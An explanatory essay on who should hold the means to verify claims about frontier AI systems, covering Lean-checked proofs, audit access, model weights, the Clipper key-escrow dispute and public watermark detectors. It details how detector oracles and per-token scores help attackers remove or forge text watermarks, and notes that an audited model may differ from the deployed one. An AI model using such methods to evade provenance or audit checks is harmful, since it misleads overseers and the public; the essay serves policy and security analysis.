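# Who should hold the means to verify claims about frontier AI systems

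## Which claims about AI systems can outsiders not check by themselves?

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, may claim that a model cannot give useful help to someone building a weapon, that its safeguards hold up against determined users, or that a certain image came from their image generator. Verifying such a claim means finding out whether it is true without relying on the company's word. Anyone can verify some claims about what AI systems produce on their own, but checking many other claims requires something the developer controls, and companies, governments and researchers disagree about who else should have it.

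Outsiders can easily check a mathematical proof by themselves if it is written in a form that software can verify. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, in November 2026, and that OpenAI released one a few hours later. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a square table of numbers. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table from additions and multiplications takes at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Few people can follow the argument, but outsiders can still check it because both companies supplied versions in Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant that anyone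 can install.

A claim that a model cannot help build a weapon has no such file to go with it.

### Machine-checked proofs

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Software does the checking because there are too many steps for a person.

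Outsiders were able to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, without access to the AI or any view on whether it was honest. Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's users and maintainers certified it a day later, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the file was Mathlib's statement and not a weaker version. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the file.

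Outsiders can be fooled by a proof checked in Lean if the paper's words don't match the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warned that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before it counts for much. In a passage reposted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the blog said that of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claimed to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proved a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code for these papers stated their main theorems, and outsiders found the gap by reading public files.

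The other danger is a fault in the checker. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on a proof. Lean's developers responded by shipping four more kernels alongside the official one. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) reported in *Riemann con leche* that a public comparison included 36 checkers by December 2026. A bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Outsiders still have to place some trust in the checkers, but there are many of them, and anyone may inspect and run them.

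This property is public verifiability: anyone can check the claim, without a secret and without trusting the checker.

### Why claims about a model are harder

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. A sceptic with a paid account asks the model for help, and it refuses. The sceptic cannot tell from the refusal whether the model lacks the knowledge or whether its training or a separate filter is blocking an answer it could give. If the answer is blocked, someone who gets around the block or steals the model can still get the help. Asking more questions does not settle the matter, because the claim covers every way of asking and the sceptic can try only some of them.

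A developer's own test report does not give outsiders enough information to check its claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observe that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its results carry over to other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They add that even a sound conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it and as people use it differently.

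Outsiders have trouble checking claims about where a piece of content came from, what a company did internally, and what a model could do with its safeguards off. They can check many other claims by themselves. For example, anyone with an account can see whether a public chatbot refuses a particular question today, or count its mistakes on a published exam.

### Three verification capabilities

A verification capability is whatever a party needs to check a claim about an AI system. Its holder is the party that has it and decides who else may use it. Three kinds matter most. They differ in what else a holder can do with them and in what happens after a leak.

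A provenance detector checks where content came from, usually using keys, which are long numbers. With a secret key, a developer can compute a file's signature, a string of characters that depends on both the key and the file's exact contents. The matching public key lets anyone confirm the signature but not make a new one, so the developer can publish that key. An image generator can attach a signed record of origin to each picture, but anyone can remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot.

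A watermark is harder to strip because it is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a list of likely ones. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary at each step into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the model leans towards the favoured words too slightly for readers to notice. A detector with the key repeats the splits and counts the favoured words. In 200 words by a human author, it should find about 100, give or take 7. A count of 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts.

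Such a detector can support the claim that a text came from a given model. The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence, because the text may come from another company's model or from someone who reworded the output. Someone with unlimited queries to the detector can keep editing a marked text until the detector no longer finds the mark. Someone with the secret key can plant the mark in a text the model never wrote. If the key leaks, the developer can replace it to protect everything the model writes from then on, but marks made with the old key no longer prove much, because a forger could have added them.

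Audit access, meaning access to a company's records and staff, lets outsiders check claims about the company's conduct, such as whether it ran the safety tests it describes, who saw the results before release, and how well it guards its models against theft. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists the documentation, data, code and models that evaluators may need, along with information on how a company makes decisions about design, testing and deployment. Brundage and colleagues would add staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. Even an auditor with good access may be deceived. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, only the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two infeasible for now.

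What an auditor reads is also valuable to competitors, and a description of weak defences is useful to a thief. A company can cancel an auditor's login at any time, but the auditor will still remember what they read. The harm depends on the secret, because engineers can repair a security flaw once they know it has leaked, but a company can't make a leaked training method secret again. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting exposure from the start, for example by showing some material only on the company's premises, to part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

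Model access, the third capability, bears on claims about dangerous abilities. It ranges from permission to send the model questions, through versions with fewer safeguards, to possession of the model weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. An evaluator can therefore try to train the refusals away and see what the model can do without them, which bears directly on the question that the sceptic with a paid account could not answer. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, argued for this in a comment that NTIA quoted, saying that auditors need resources to simulate what a malicious actor could do with stolen weights.

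Anyone who holds a model's weights can also use it for everything else it is good for, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Nothing can reverse a leak. A developer can shut off an evaluator's account, but it can't shut off a copied set of weights, which runs on the copier's machines without needing to contact the developer and can easily be copied again. If the developer releases a better model a few months later, the leaked one will matter less to competitors but will still be just as useful for making a weapon.

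The claims that most need checking can therefore be the riskiest to check. An error about whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay is unpleasant for the student, and the key behind the detector can be replaced. But an error about weapons could kill many people, and the most thorough check uses the one capability that nobody can take back.

### Four possible holders

The developer holds the keys, records and weights by default because it creates them. Leaving them with the developer adds no new place from which they could leak. But it also puts the company with the most to gain from a good result in charge of producing it, which Brundage and colleagues call "grading their own homework".

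A government can compel a company to cooperate, which no private body can do, and it already keeps comparably serious secrets. But its police and intelligence services may want the means of verification for their own purposes. A similar worry arose in the 1990s, when the US government proposed to hold spare keys to encrypted telephones through its Clipper chip. This was an example of key escrow, in which someone deposits a copy of a secret key with another party, who may use it under stated conditions. A government can also influence how the means of verification are used without holding them itself. NTIA envisaged a role for government in helping independent evaluators get access, with controls on the risks.

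A third-party evaluator is an organisation, neither developer nor government, that tests or audits AI systems. Brundage and colleagues favour giving such evaluators the means to verify claims, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and agility. Several of them work at organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they have a stake in the question, but they openly acknowledge its present weaknesses. Evaluators mostly get non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

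The last option is to give everyone the means to verify, as with Lean proofs and public keys. For a watermark detector, that would mean a website or downloadable program open to all, and for a model, publishing the weights.

Mixed arrangements are also possible, and in these it matters who controls each part. For example, a developer might keep the weights on its own machines while an evaluator chooses the tests, or a government might license the evaluators without ever seeing a model itself.

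### Five tests for a holder

Each of these candidates has to face the same questions.

1. Will the holder report truthfully? A company with a product to sell has a reason to shade a bad result, and so does an evaluator that hopes the company will hire it again. A ministry that has staked its reputation on a national AI champion is hardly neutral either.
2. Can the holder abuse the capability? This covers forging a watermark, passing on trade secrets and running a model for one's own purposes. It includes selective use, such as checking only the claims of a rival.
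3. Does the arrangement raise the risk of a leak? Every further copy, account and employee gives a thief another way in. The answer weighs most where the developer cannot replace what leaks.
4. Can others check the checker? They might repeat the test, inspect the tool or audit the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" on the model of the US board that oversees the accounting firms that audit public companies.
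5. Does the capability survive if the holder closes or refuses? A detector on a company's server is gone when the company goes bankrupt, or when it simply decides to stop answering.

A Lean proof does well on every test. If someone misreports a check, others who repeat it will soon contradict them. The file contains no secret to abuse or leak, and copies of the proof and the checkers would remain usable after Alpöge and Lean's developers were gone. With AI models, doing well on some of these tests can mean doing badly on another. If a developer published its model's weights, any competent laboratory could repeat a safety test, even after the developer had closed, but anyone who wanted the model for a weapon would have it too.

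## What did the dispute over escrowed encryption keys show?

Since the 1990s, governments and cryptographers have argued over whether anyone besides the users of an encrypted system should be able to unlock it. Officials wanted spare keys so that police could keep listening to suspects, and many cryptographers thought spare keys would make everyone less safe. The dispute left a detailed record of designs, attacks and break-ins. Some of its lessons apply to the keys, records and model weights needed to check AI systems, but others depend on features of wiretapping that AI verification does not share.

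### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls, making it impractical for criminals or police to listen in. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that US officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative that police could unlock, and AT&T agreed to switch. The Clinton administration announced the plan, which centred on a chip called Clipper, in April 1993. Companies could sell strong encryption freely at home but needed an arms licence to export it, so as an incentive the government would let them export products with the new system.

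The plan, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes it, worked as follows.

1. At the factory, each chip received a serial number and a secret key of its own, the unit key, which nobody could change during the chip's life. The government would split the unit key into two parts and deposit one with the Department of Commerce and the other with the Treasury. Neither part was any use alone.
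2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a session key, a fresh 80-bit key for that call only. The chips used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret.
3. The sending chip also transmitted a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all the chips.
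4. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a field with a valid checksum.
5. Police who had tapped the line opened the field with the family key and read the serial number. They presented it to the two agencies along with a court's authorisation, combined the two parts of the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

Each telephone's unit key was permanent, so anyone who had it could decrypt every call to or from that telephone. Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary, even for federal agencies. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its secure telephones, including models without the chip. No other company ever made a full product with the system.

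### How a user could defeat the escrow

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wondered what stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a usable access field. The NSA gave him prototype computer encryption cards that used the same escrow scheme as Clipper, and agreed to let him publish his findings.

Blaze (1994) points out in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a receiving chip lacks the sender's unit key, so it cannot open the encrypted copy of the session key to see whether it is genuine. It can only test a checksum sent in the same field. The checksum depends on the session key, a starting value for the message and the rest of the field. Blaze tried sending a field from an earlier session and one with a single bit changed, but the card rejected both. He could not insert a correct checksum either, because he lacked the family key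 that encrypted the field.

He could guess, however. A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. If a user makes up a random string of 128 bits, the chip decrypts it into another random-looking string, and the checksum in that string will be right about once in 65,536 tries. The user's own card can test each guess before anything goes to the receiver. On Blaze's equipment a test took about 38 milliseconds, so the average search took

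65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds,

or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working in parallel would bring that under 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the successful string and decrypt the message as usual. Police who opened the same string would find a valid checksum beside a meaningless serial number and a meaningless key.

Blaze built a working version for storing encrypted files, where a delay of 30 to 50 minutes hardly mattered because the search ran in the background. Email and faxes could also tolerate a delay, but telephone calls could not, and he acknowledged that calls were perhaps the government's richest source of intelligence from wiretaps. Two users who both wanted to evade the escrow did not need to search. The receiver could generate a valid field on their own card and feed it back to the same card, so the sender never transmitted one.

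The flaw was hard to repair. A longer checksum would have made guessing impractical, but the field had no spare room, and enlarging it meant re-engineering the chips and the products around them. Blaze suggested leaving 16 bits of the session key out of the field to make room for a 32-bit checksum, and letting police find the missing bits by trial and error. Slowing each check to two seconds would have made the search only about 50 times longer, and it would have annoyed honest callers. If a chip shut down after too many invalid fields, an attacker could disable it by sending noise.

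NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that escrow had met its basic design goal of secure communications that still allowed lawful wiretaps, and that no other available technology did so. Blaze's attack defeated a safeguard for the police, who took no part in the conversation and had to rely on a chip in the user's hands. It did not let anyone listen to other people's conversations, so users' own security was intact.

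### Kerckhoffs's principle and the secret cipher

Critics also asked why anyone should trust a cipher they could not inspect. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs had argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The National Research Council endorsed the same principle in 1996 and added that the key should be easy to change. A stolen key is much easier to replace than a stolen design. And when many people have publicly tried and failed to break a design, users have a reason to trust it that they lack with a secret one.

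The NSA let a few outside experts with security clearances examine Skipjack. With limited time and resources, they found no way to break it much faster than trying every key, and everyone else had to trust their finding.

The government kept Skipjack secret to stop foreign adversaries from learning from the cipher and to stop people from writing their own Skipjack software without the access field. The NSA published it in 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. The cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found a way to break a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling faster than by trying every key, but it did not work on the full cipher. The experts' verdict held up, though publication came too late to win Clipper any trust.

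### The case for escrow

The officials who defended escrow had a real problem. They saw three options: do nothing and lose many wiretaps, promote weak encryption and leave everyone poorly protected, or promote strong encryption with a spare key. In *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and Miles Smid, who managed a security group at NIST, described the aim as strong security for communications in general, with authorised government access to particular ones.

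Most calls and files at the time were not encrypted. The National Research Council's committee found that wide use of escrowed encryption would have improved confidentiality, though less than encryption without a spare key would have. Businesses could also have used escrow to recover files after losing a key. Officials admitted that some criminals would avoid telephones the government could unlock, but they hoped that a good escrowed product would shrink the market for products that police could not open, so that fewer criminals would come across them.

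The committee recommended that the government try escrow on its own communications and stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale, and the people with the most to hide would have the strongest motive to evade it. The committee also worried about imposing one solution on a fast-changing industry. Its most important reason was that nobody knew whether customers would want escrow, or in what form.

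James Comey, then director of the FBI, renewed the case for access in 2014. He wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear rules, and argued that companies could manage the security risks better by designing access in than by patching it in later. In 1992 an FBI unit had wrongly warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. Blaze reported in 2011 that investigators had met encryption in only six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretap cases, and that it had not kept them from the evidence in any of the six. Phones and messaging apps did not yet commonly encrypt everything by default, so those figures count against the 1992 forecast more than against Comey.

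### The case against escrow

Eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, made the best-known technical case against escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They set aside the political questions and asked what any system would need in order to give police fast, secret access. Any such system would require someone to keep extremely sensitive keys for years and have them ready at all hours.

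Such a collection of keys would be a far more valuable target than any single user's key. Thieves might break in, and an employee might sell keys or give them up under blackmail. Splitting each key between two agents would reduce the danger, but it would at least double the agents' costs, and police would still have the whole key in one place. An agent that could decrypt years of its customers' data might also go bankrupt or be bought by one of their competitors.

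Complexity was the other main worry. The authors counted more than 800 encryption products worldwide and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. US rules gave the agents two hours to answer a request, day or night. In that time they would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, find the right key and send it securely. A mistake at any step could give a key to the wrong person.

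All eleven returned to the subject, with four new co-authors, when Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for access again. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued that escrow would now do more damage because it conflicted with two improvements in security. Many systems had begun to delete the key to each conversation as soon as it ended, so that a thief who broke in later could not read old messages, but an escrow agent's key would make those messages readable again. Newer systems also used one key both to encrypt a message and to prove who sent it, so someone with a spare copy could forge messages as well as read them.

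"Keys Under Doormats" suggested that the greatest obstacle might be the number of governments seeking access. If Britain can demand access to an American company's messages, so can China, and a British company with Chinese users may face demands from both governments. Neither country would accept an escrow agent based in the other. The paper offered no obvious way to decide which governments respected the law enough to take part.

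The arguments in both papers are based on their authors' experience of how secure systems fail, since nobody had run key escrow for the general public on a large scale. The closest evidence comes from telephone networks, where carriers' equipment had built-in wiretapping functions.

### What happened to built-in access

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped the mobile phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. They used functions built for lawful wiretapping in a telephone switch that Ericsson had supplied to Vodafone Greece. Abelson and colleagues explained in 2015 that Vodafone had never bought these functions, which came with an upgrade in 2003. Because the company had not arranged to use them, it lacked the auditing features that might have revealed their misuse. It discovered the taps only when some text messages failed to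 reach their recipients.

Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including politicians, judges and journalists, seemingly for money. When the NSA tested telephone switches designed to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one submitted.

US carriers suffered a much larger intrusion two decades later. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected carriers.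 The announcement did not establish that the hackers got in through the wiretapping systems, so this case is weaker evidence than the Greek one that built-in access gives intruders a way in. It does show that foreign spies seek records of whom the police are watching.

Britain's dispute with Apple is about access to stored data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection creates and keeps the keys to a user's iCloud account on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the contents even with a warrant. According to Martin (2026), in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read this data. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means to help with investigations. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025 instead of building a way to read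 the protected data. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a complaint that the charity, the campaign group Liberty and two others filed in March 2025.

The government later narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and Apple went back to court over the new version, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. Officials refused for almost two years to admit that any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed the notice's existence on November 19, 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports that the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, the notice's contents remain unpublished, and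 a full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Much of the case against escrow depends on the police wanting access to almost everyone's communications, within hours and without the owner's knowledge. Someone checking an AI company needs far less, because few companies train frontier models, they know when an evaluator is at work, and a test can take weeks. The objections about thousands of agencies and two-hour deadlines therefore mostly don't apply. Abelson and colleagues themselves observed in 2015 that many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, and that this works tolerably well within a company, or in a well-regulated industry in one country. Auditing a few AI developers is closer to those cases than to giving police access to everyone's communications.

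Escrow also removed the vigilance of the key's owner, which Abelson and colleagues in 1997 called the first line of defence against misuse. AI verification can keep this defence, because a developer can record everything an evaluator does and close the account if something looks wrong. Vodafone Greece had no such records. A developer that keeps a version of its model without safeguards for testing has something like Vodafone's dormant wiretap on its computers, so it should log each use and switch the version off between tests.

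The two disputes differ in whose secrets are at stake. Escrow would have put at risk the private conversations of people suspected of nothing. Checking an AI developer's claim mostly exposes the company, which chose to make the claim, often to win customers or reassure regulators. The privacy objection is therefore much weaker for AI, unless an auditor's access to company records includes users' conversations with a chatbot. The National Research Council also recorded a fear that even voluntary escrow would create offices and procedures that a later government could use to impose harsher rules. That fear applies to AI as well, since an agency that obtained a model for safety tests might later use it for intelligence work. If the terms of its access were as secret as Britain's notice to Apple, outsiders would struggle to find out.

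Blaze's attack has a close counterpart in AI auditing. The receiving chip could confirm that an access field had the right form but not that it contained a real key. Similarly, an auditor may test a model that behaves well without knowing whether customers use that same model. The auditor needs a way to confirm that the tested model is the one in service, and the developer should not be able to fake that confirmation on its own equipment.

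Someone who steals an escrow key can read conversations, including any recorded before the theft, while someone who steals a watermark key can forge marks but can't read anything. The 1997 paper drew a similar contrast between escrow agents and authorities that vouch for people's identities. A thief with such an authority's key can forge its certificates, but the theft of an escrow agent's keys may expose all of the agent's customers.

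Forgery is the smaller harm in that comparison, yet the authors were stricter about keys that allow it. They saw no legitimate reason for anyone to hold a spare copy of a signing key, since an owner who loses one can cancel it and get another. The National Research Council also wanted such keys to stay with their users, warning that even a hint of officials forging signatures would destroy more trust than the power to forge them was worth. The same reasoning applies to watermarks. If a government has the secret key as well as the developer, nobody can tell from a mark which of them put it there. But a secret-key watermark, unlike a signature, has no public key for checking, so a developer that rightly refuses to share the secret key is the only one who can check for the mark.

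The old warning about valuable targets is more serious for model weights. Clipper's unit key was permanent, but the owner of a compromised telephone could replace the telephone. A developer has no similar remedy for stolen weights. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a watermark key is a good secret to depend on because the developer can change it, and weights are a bad one. The nearest equivalent of escrow would be to deposit a copy of the weights with a government or evaluator, which would give thieves another place to steal them from.

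An evaluator can often work without a copy, however, and the escrow debate produced a similar proposal. The National Research Council suggested letting approved companies buy stronger American encryption abroad if they agreed to hand over decrypted messages on a lawful request and, where necessary, to prove that these matched the encrypted originals. The companies could keep their own keys. An AI developer could similarly keep its weights, run the tests that an evaluator chose and prove that the results came from the right model, though the arrangement would be only as reliable as that proof.

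As with escrow, more than one government will want access. If an American agency can demand the weights of a British company's model, British, European and Chinese officials can ask for them too, and every copy adds to the risk. Allied governments that want to know whether a model can help build a weapon could avoid this by sharing a single test result. Escrow had no equivalent, because each police force that wanted to read a message needed to unlock it. A rival government, though, would have little reason to believe the shared result and strong reason to ask for the weights.

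## What happens to a watermark if everyone can use the detector?

A developer can let anyone use its watermark detector without sharing the key, by running a website that checks submitted files for the mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool of this kind for images and audio. Most developers of text watermarks have kept their detectors private, because a detector's answers can help someone remove or fake the mark. How much they help depends on how the mark works and how detailed the answers are.

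### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several suitable words to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model uses a random number to choose. With a watermark, it uses a calculation based on a secret key and the few words just before, and the results look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation for each word of a finished text and check whether the words match it more often than chance would explain.

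In the simple scheme described earlier, the detector counts how many words fall in the half of the vocabulary that the key favours. In 200 words by a human author it expects 100 matches, with a typical deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If it counts 130 matches, the score is

(130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2.

Chance alone produces a score that high in about 1 text in 90,000. A service that used this threshold on a million human-written texts would still wrongly flag about 11. In a 40-word text, the same proportion of matches (26) gives a score of only 1.9, which chance produces in about 1 text in 35.

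The watermark also works only where the model has more than one sensible continuation. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one, so the key can't affect the choice. Anthropic expects the watermark to be sparse in factual passages and computer code, and perhaps undetectable in an essay that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. A positive result means that Claude was probably involved, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

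Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It chooses each word by a kind of knockout tournament instead of favouring half the vocabulary. The model draws several candidates at random from its own probabilities, so a likely word may enter more than once, as in "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". In each round, the key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the last round goes into the text.

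Four candidates need two rounds. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tests the method with 30 rounds. This is practical because software can calculate the outcome without drawing every candidate. The detector recomputes the scores of the words in the text and adds them up over all the rounds. Unmarked text should average half a point per word per round, and marked text more.

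The simple scheme makes a model use favoured words more often than it otherwise would. A tournament avoids this because, averaged over all possible keys, each word wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it. Anthropic reports that when Google used the watermark on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, a guide for developers, describes using a list of keys and a detector trained for each configuration. In both schemes, detection still depends on secrets that the marking software also uses.

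### One key, two powers

A detector uses the watermark's key to work out which words are favoured at each step, then counts how many of them appear in the text. Anyone who holds the key can therefore also write a text full of favoured words that will pass as the model's own, or remove a watermark by replacing those words. A digital signature is made with a secret key and checked with a public one, but a secret-key watermark uses the same key for marking and detection, as AIhub's notation shows.

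A query service shares only the ability to detect a watermark. The user submits a text and gets an answer, and the provider can record the request, limit the number of requests or close the account. Google has given trusted testers access to a detector, and Anthropic gives access to approved organisations. Users have to show their text to the provider and trust its answer.

Even this limited access helps someone who wants to remove a mark, because they can stop editing as soon as the answer changes. Without a detector, they have to guess how much editing is enough and may spoil the text by doing too much. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026), a paper on watermarking computer code, calls this conflict between verifiability and security the "detection dilemma". In its example, a program has 10 to 30 places that an attacker could change, and the number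 of queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of places.

Better protection for the key does not solve the problem, because an attacker only needs to know whether a file carries the mark. One earlier scheme for marking code puts the check inside a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except whether the file is marked, but that still gives the attacker the answer. Choi and colleagues therefore let only the provider run the detector, and suggest limiting the rate of requests and filtering out repeated ones.

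### The music industry's challenge

The music industry faced this problem in September 2000, when the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an anti-piracy consortium, invited the public to attack four watermarks and two other security technologies. SDMI was considering hidden marks in songs as a way to control copying. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001) describes how a team from Princeton, Rice and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto took up the challenge without documentation or direct access to the software that embedded and detected the marks.

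Freedom to Tinker's *How Watermarks Fail* (2006), a blog post by a member of the team, reports that they also compared marked music with unmarked copies of the same music, which shows where a mark lies. They also used an "oracle", meaning any detector that tells an attacker whether a particular file still has a detectable mark. An oracle is useful even to an attacker who doesn't know how the detector works.

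The cash prize required the team to stay silent, and they declined it, according to a post on the forum Slashdot. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported that in April 2001 a lawyer for SDMI sent them a letter warning that disclosing what they had learned could lead to legal action under a US copyright law. The researchers withdrew their paper from a workshop in Pittsburgh that month, but IT World Canada reported that they later presented it at a security conference in Washington. The episode supports both sides of the argument about openness. Access to a detector helped the attackers, but without outside attackers the public would have had to rely on the consortium's account of how strong its marks were.

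Freedom to Tinker concluded that watermarks work best when nobody outside can use the detector, for example when a music company searches radio broadcasts for its own mark. They are weaker when every music player contains a detector, and weakest when customers receive individually marked copies and everyone knows how to read the marks. Min Wu, who was on the SDMI team, still makes a similar argument. In *Position*, a paper on watermarks for three-dimensional scenes, Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026) complain that several recent systems assume a publicly available detector and overlook what the industry learned decades ago. They recommend a closed portal that gives identified users a limited number of queries.

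The music case applies only partly to AI text. A copied song is worth little if it no longer sounds like the original, so a pirate has to remove the watermark without changing the sound much. A student hiding the use of a chatbot can accept a completely reworded essay, and doesn't need a detector to get one.

### How much a public detector adds

Attackers can remove a watermark to get AI text past a teacher or a spam filter. They can also forge one to blame a provider for something its model never wrote, such as a defamatory sentence, or to make a genuine photograph look artificial. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind is cautious about its image watermark, which Google had by then put on more than ten billion images and video frames. Attackers have the least to work with when the detector is only used inside the company. If the company publishes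 the detection model itself, the watermark becomes particularly easy to remove, and attackers may learn things that help them attack the company's other models. A provider can update its detector at any time but can't update the marks in images that people have already downloaded.

People can also remove or forge watermarks without a detector. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that researchers had found text watermarks easy to remove and possible to copy. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how much a public detector helps attackers, which Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured. They had a model answer 1,000 questions in watermarked text, averaging about 360 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, and tried to remove the watermarks. They also tried to add watermarks to human answers.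 They set the detector to flag about 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts by mistake.

The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the detector, for one watermark that uses two keys and no defence against tampering.

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answers | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
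| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

Yes-or-no answers from the detector helped attackers a little with removing the watermark and hardly at all with forging it. They also let attackers change the text slightly less. Detailed scores were far more dangerous, and on another watermark they raised the success rate of forgery by rephrasing from 0.4% to 78.6%. A single overall score for the text was about as useful to attackers as a score for every token.

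These results come from fairly small open models and simple attacks. A stronger rephrasing model would probably remove more watermarks without a detector, so having one would help an attacker less. For text, the risk of removal is therefore a weak reason to deny the public yes-or-no answers, provided the service limits how often people can ask. Scores and the key should still be kept private because they could help people forge watermarks.

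A public detector also has benefits. Outsiders have no good way to judge whether a closed detector is secure or even correct, so people accused because of a positive result can't tell how reliable it is. With a public one, a small newspaper or a teacher could check a text without a special relationship with the provider, and other platforms could build the detector into their own tools. Milis and colleagues add that people increasingly receive messages from AI agents acting for someone else. Most senders have no reason to tamper with the watermark, so a detector would still be useful even if a determined cheat could evade it.

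A further benefit is that users would not have to trust the provider, which has an interest in the answer when someone asks whether its model wrote a harmful text. Users must be able to run the check themselves, though, because on a website open to everyone the provider still produces the answer.

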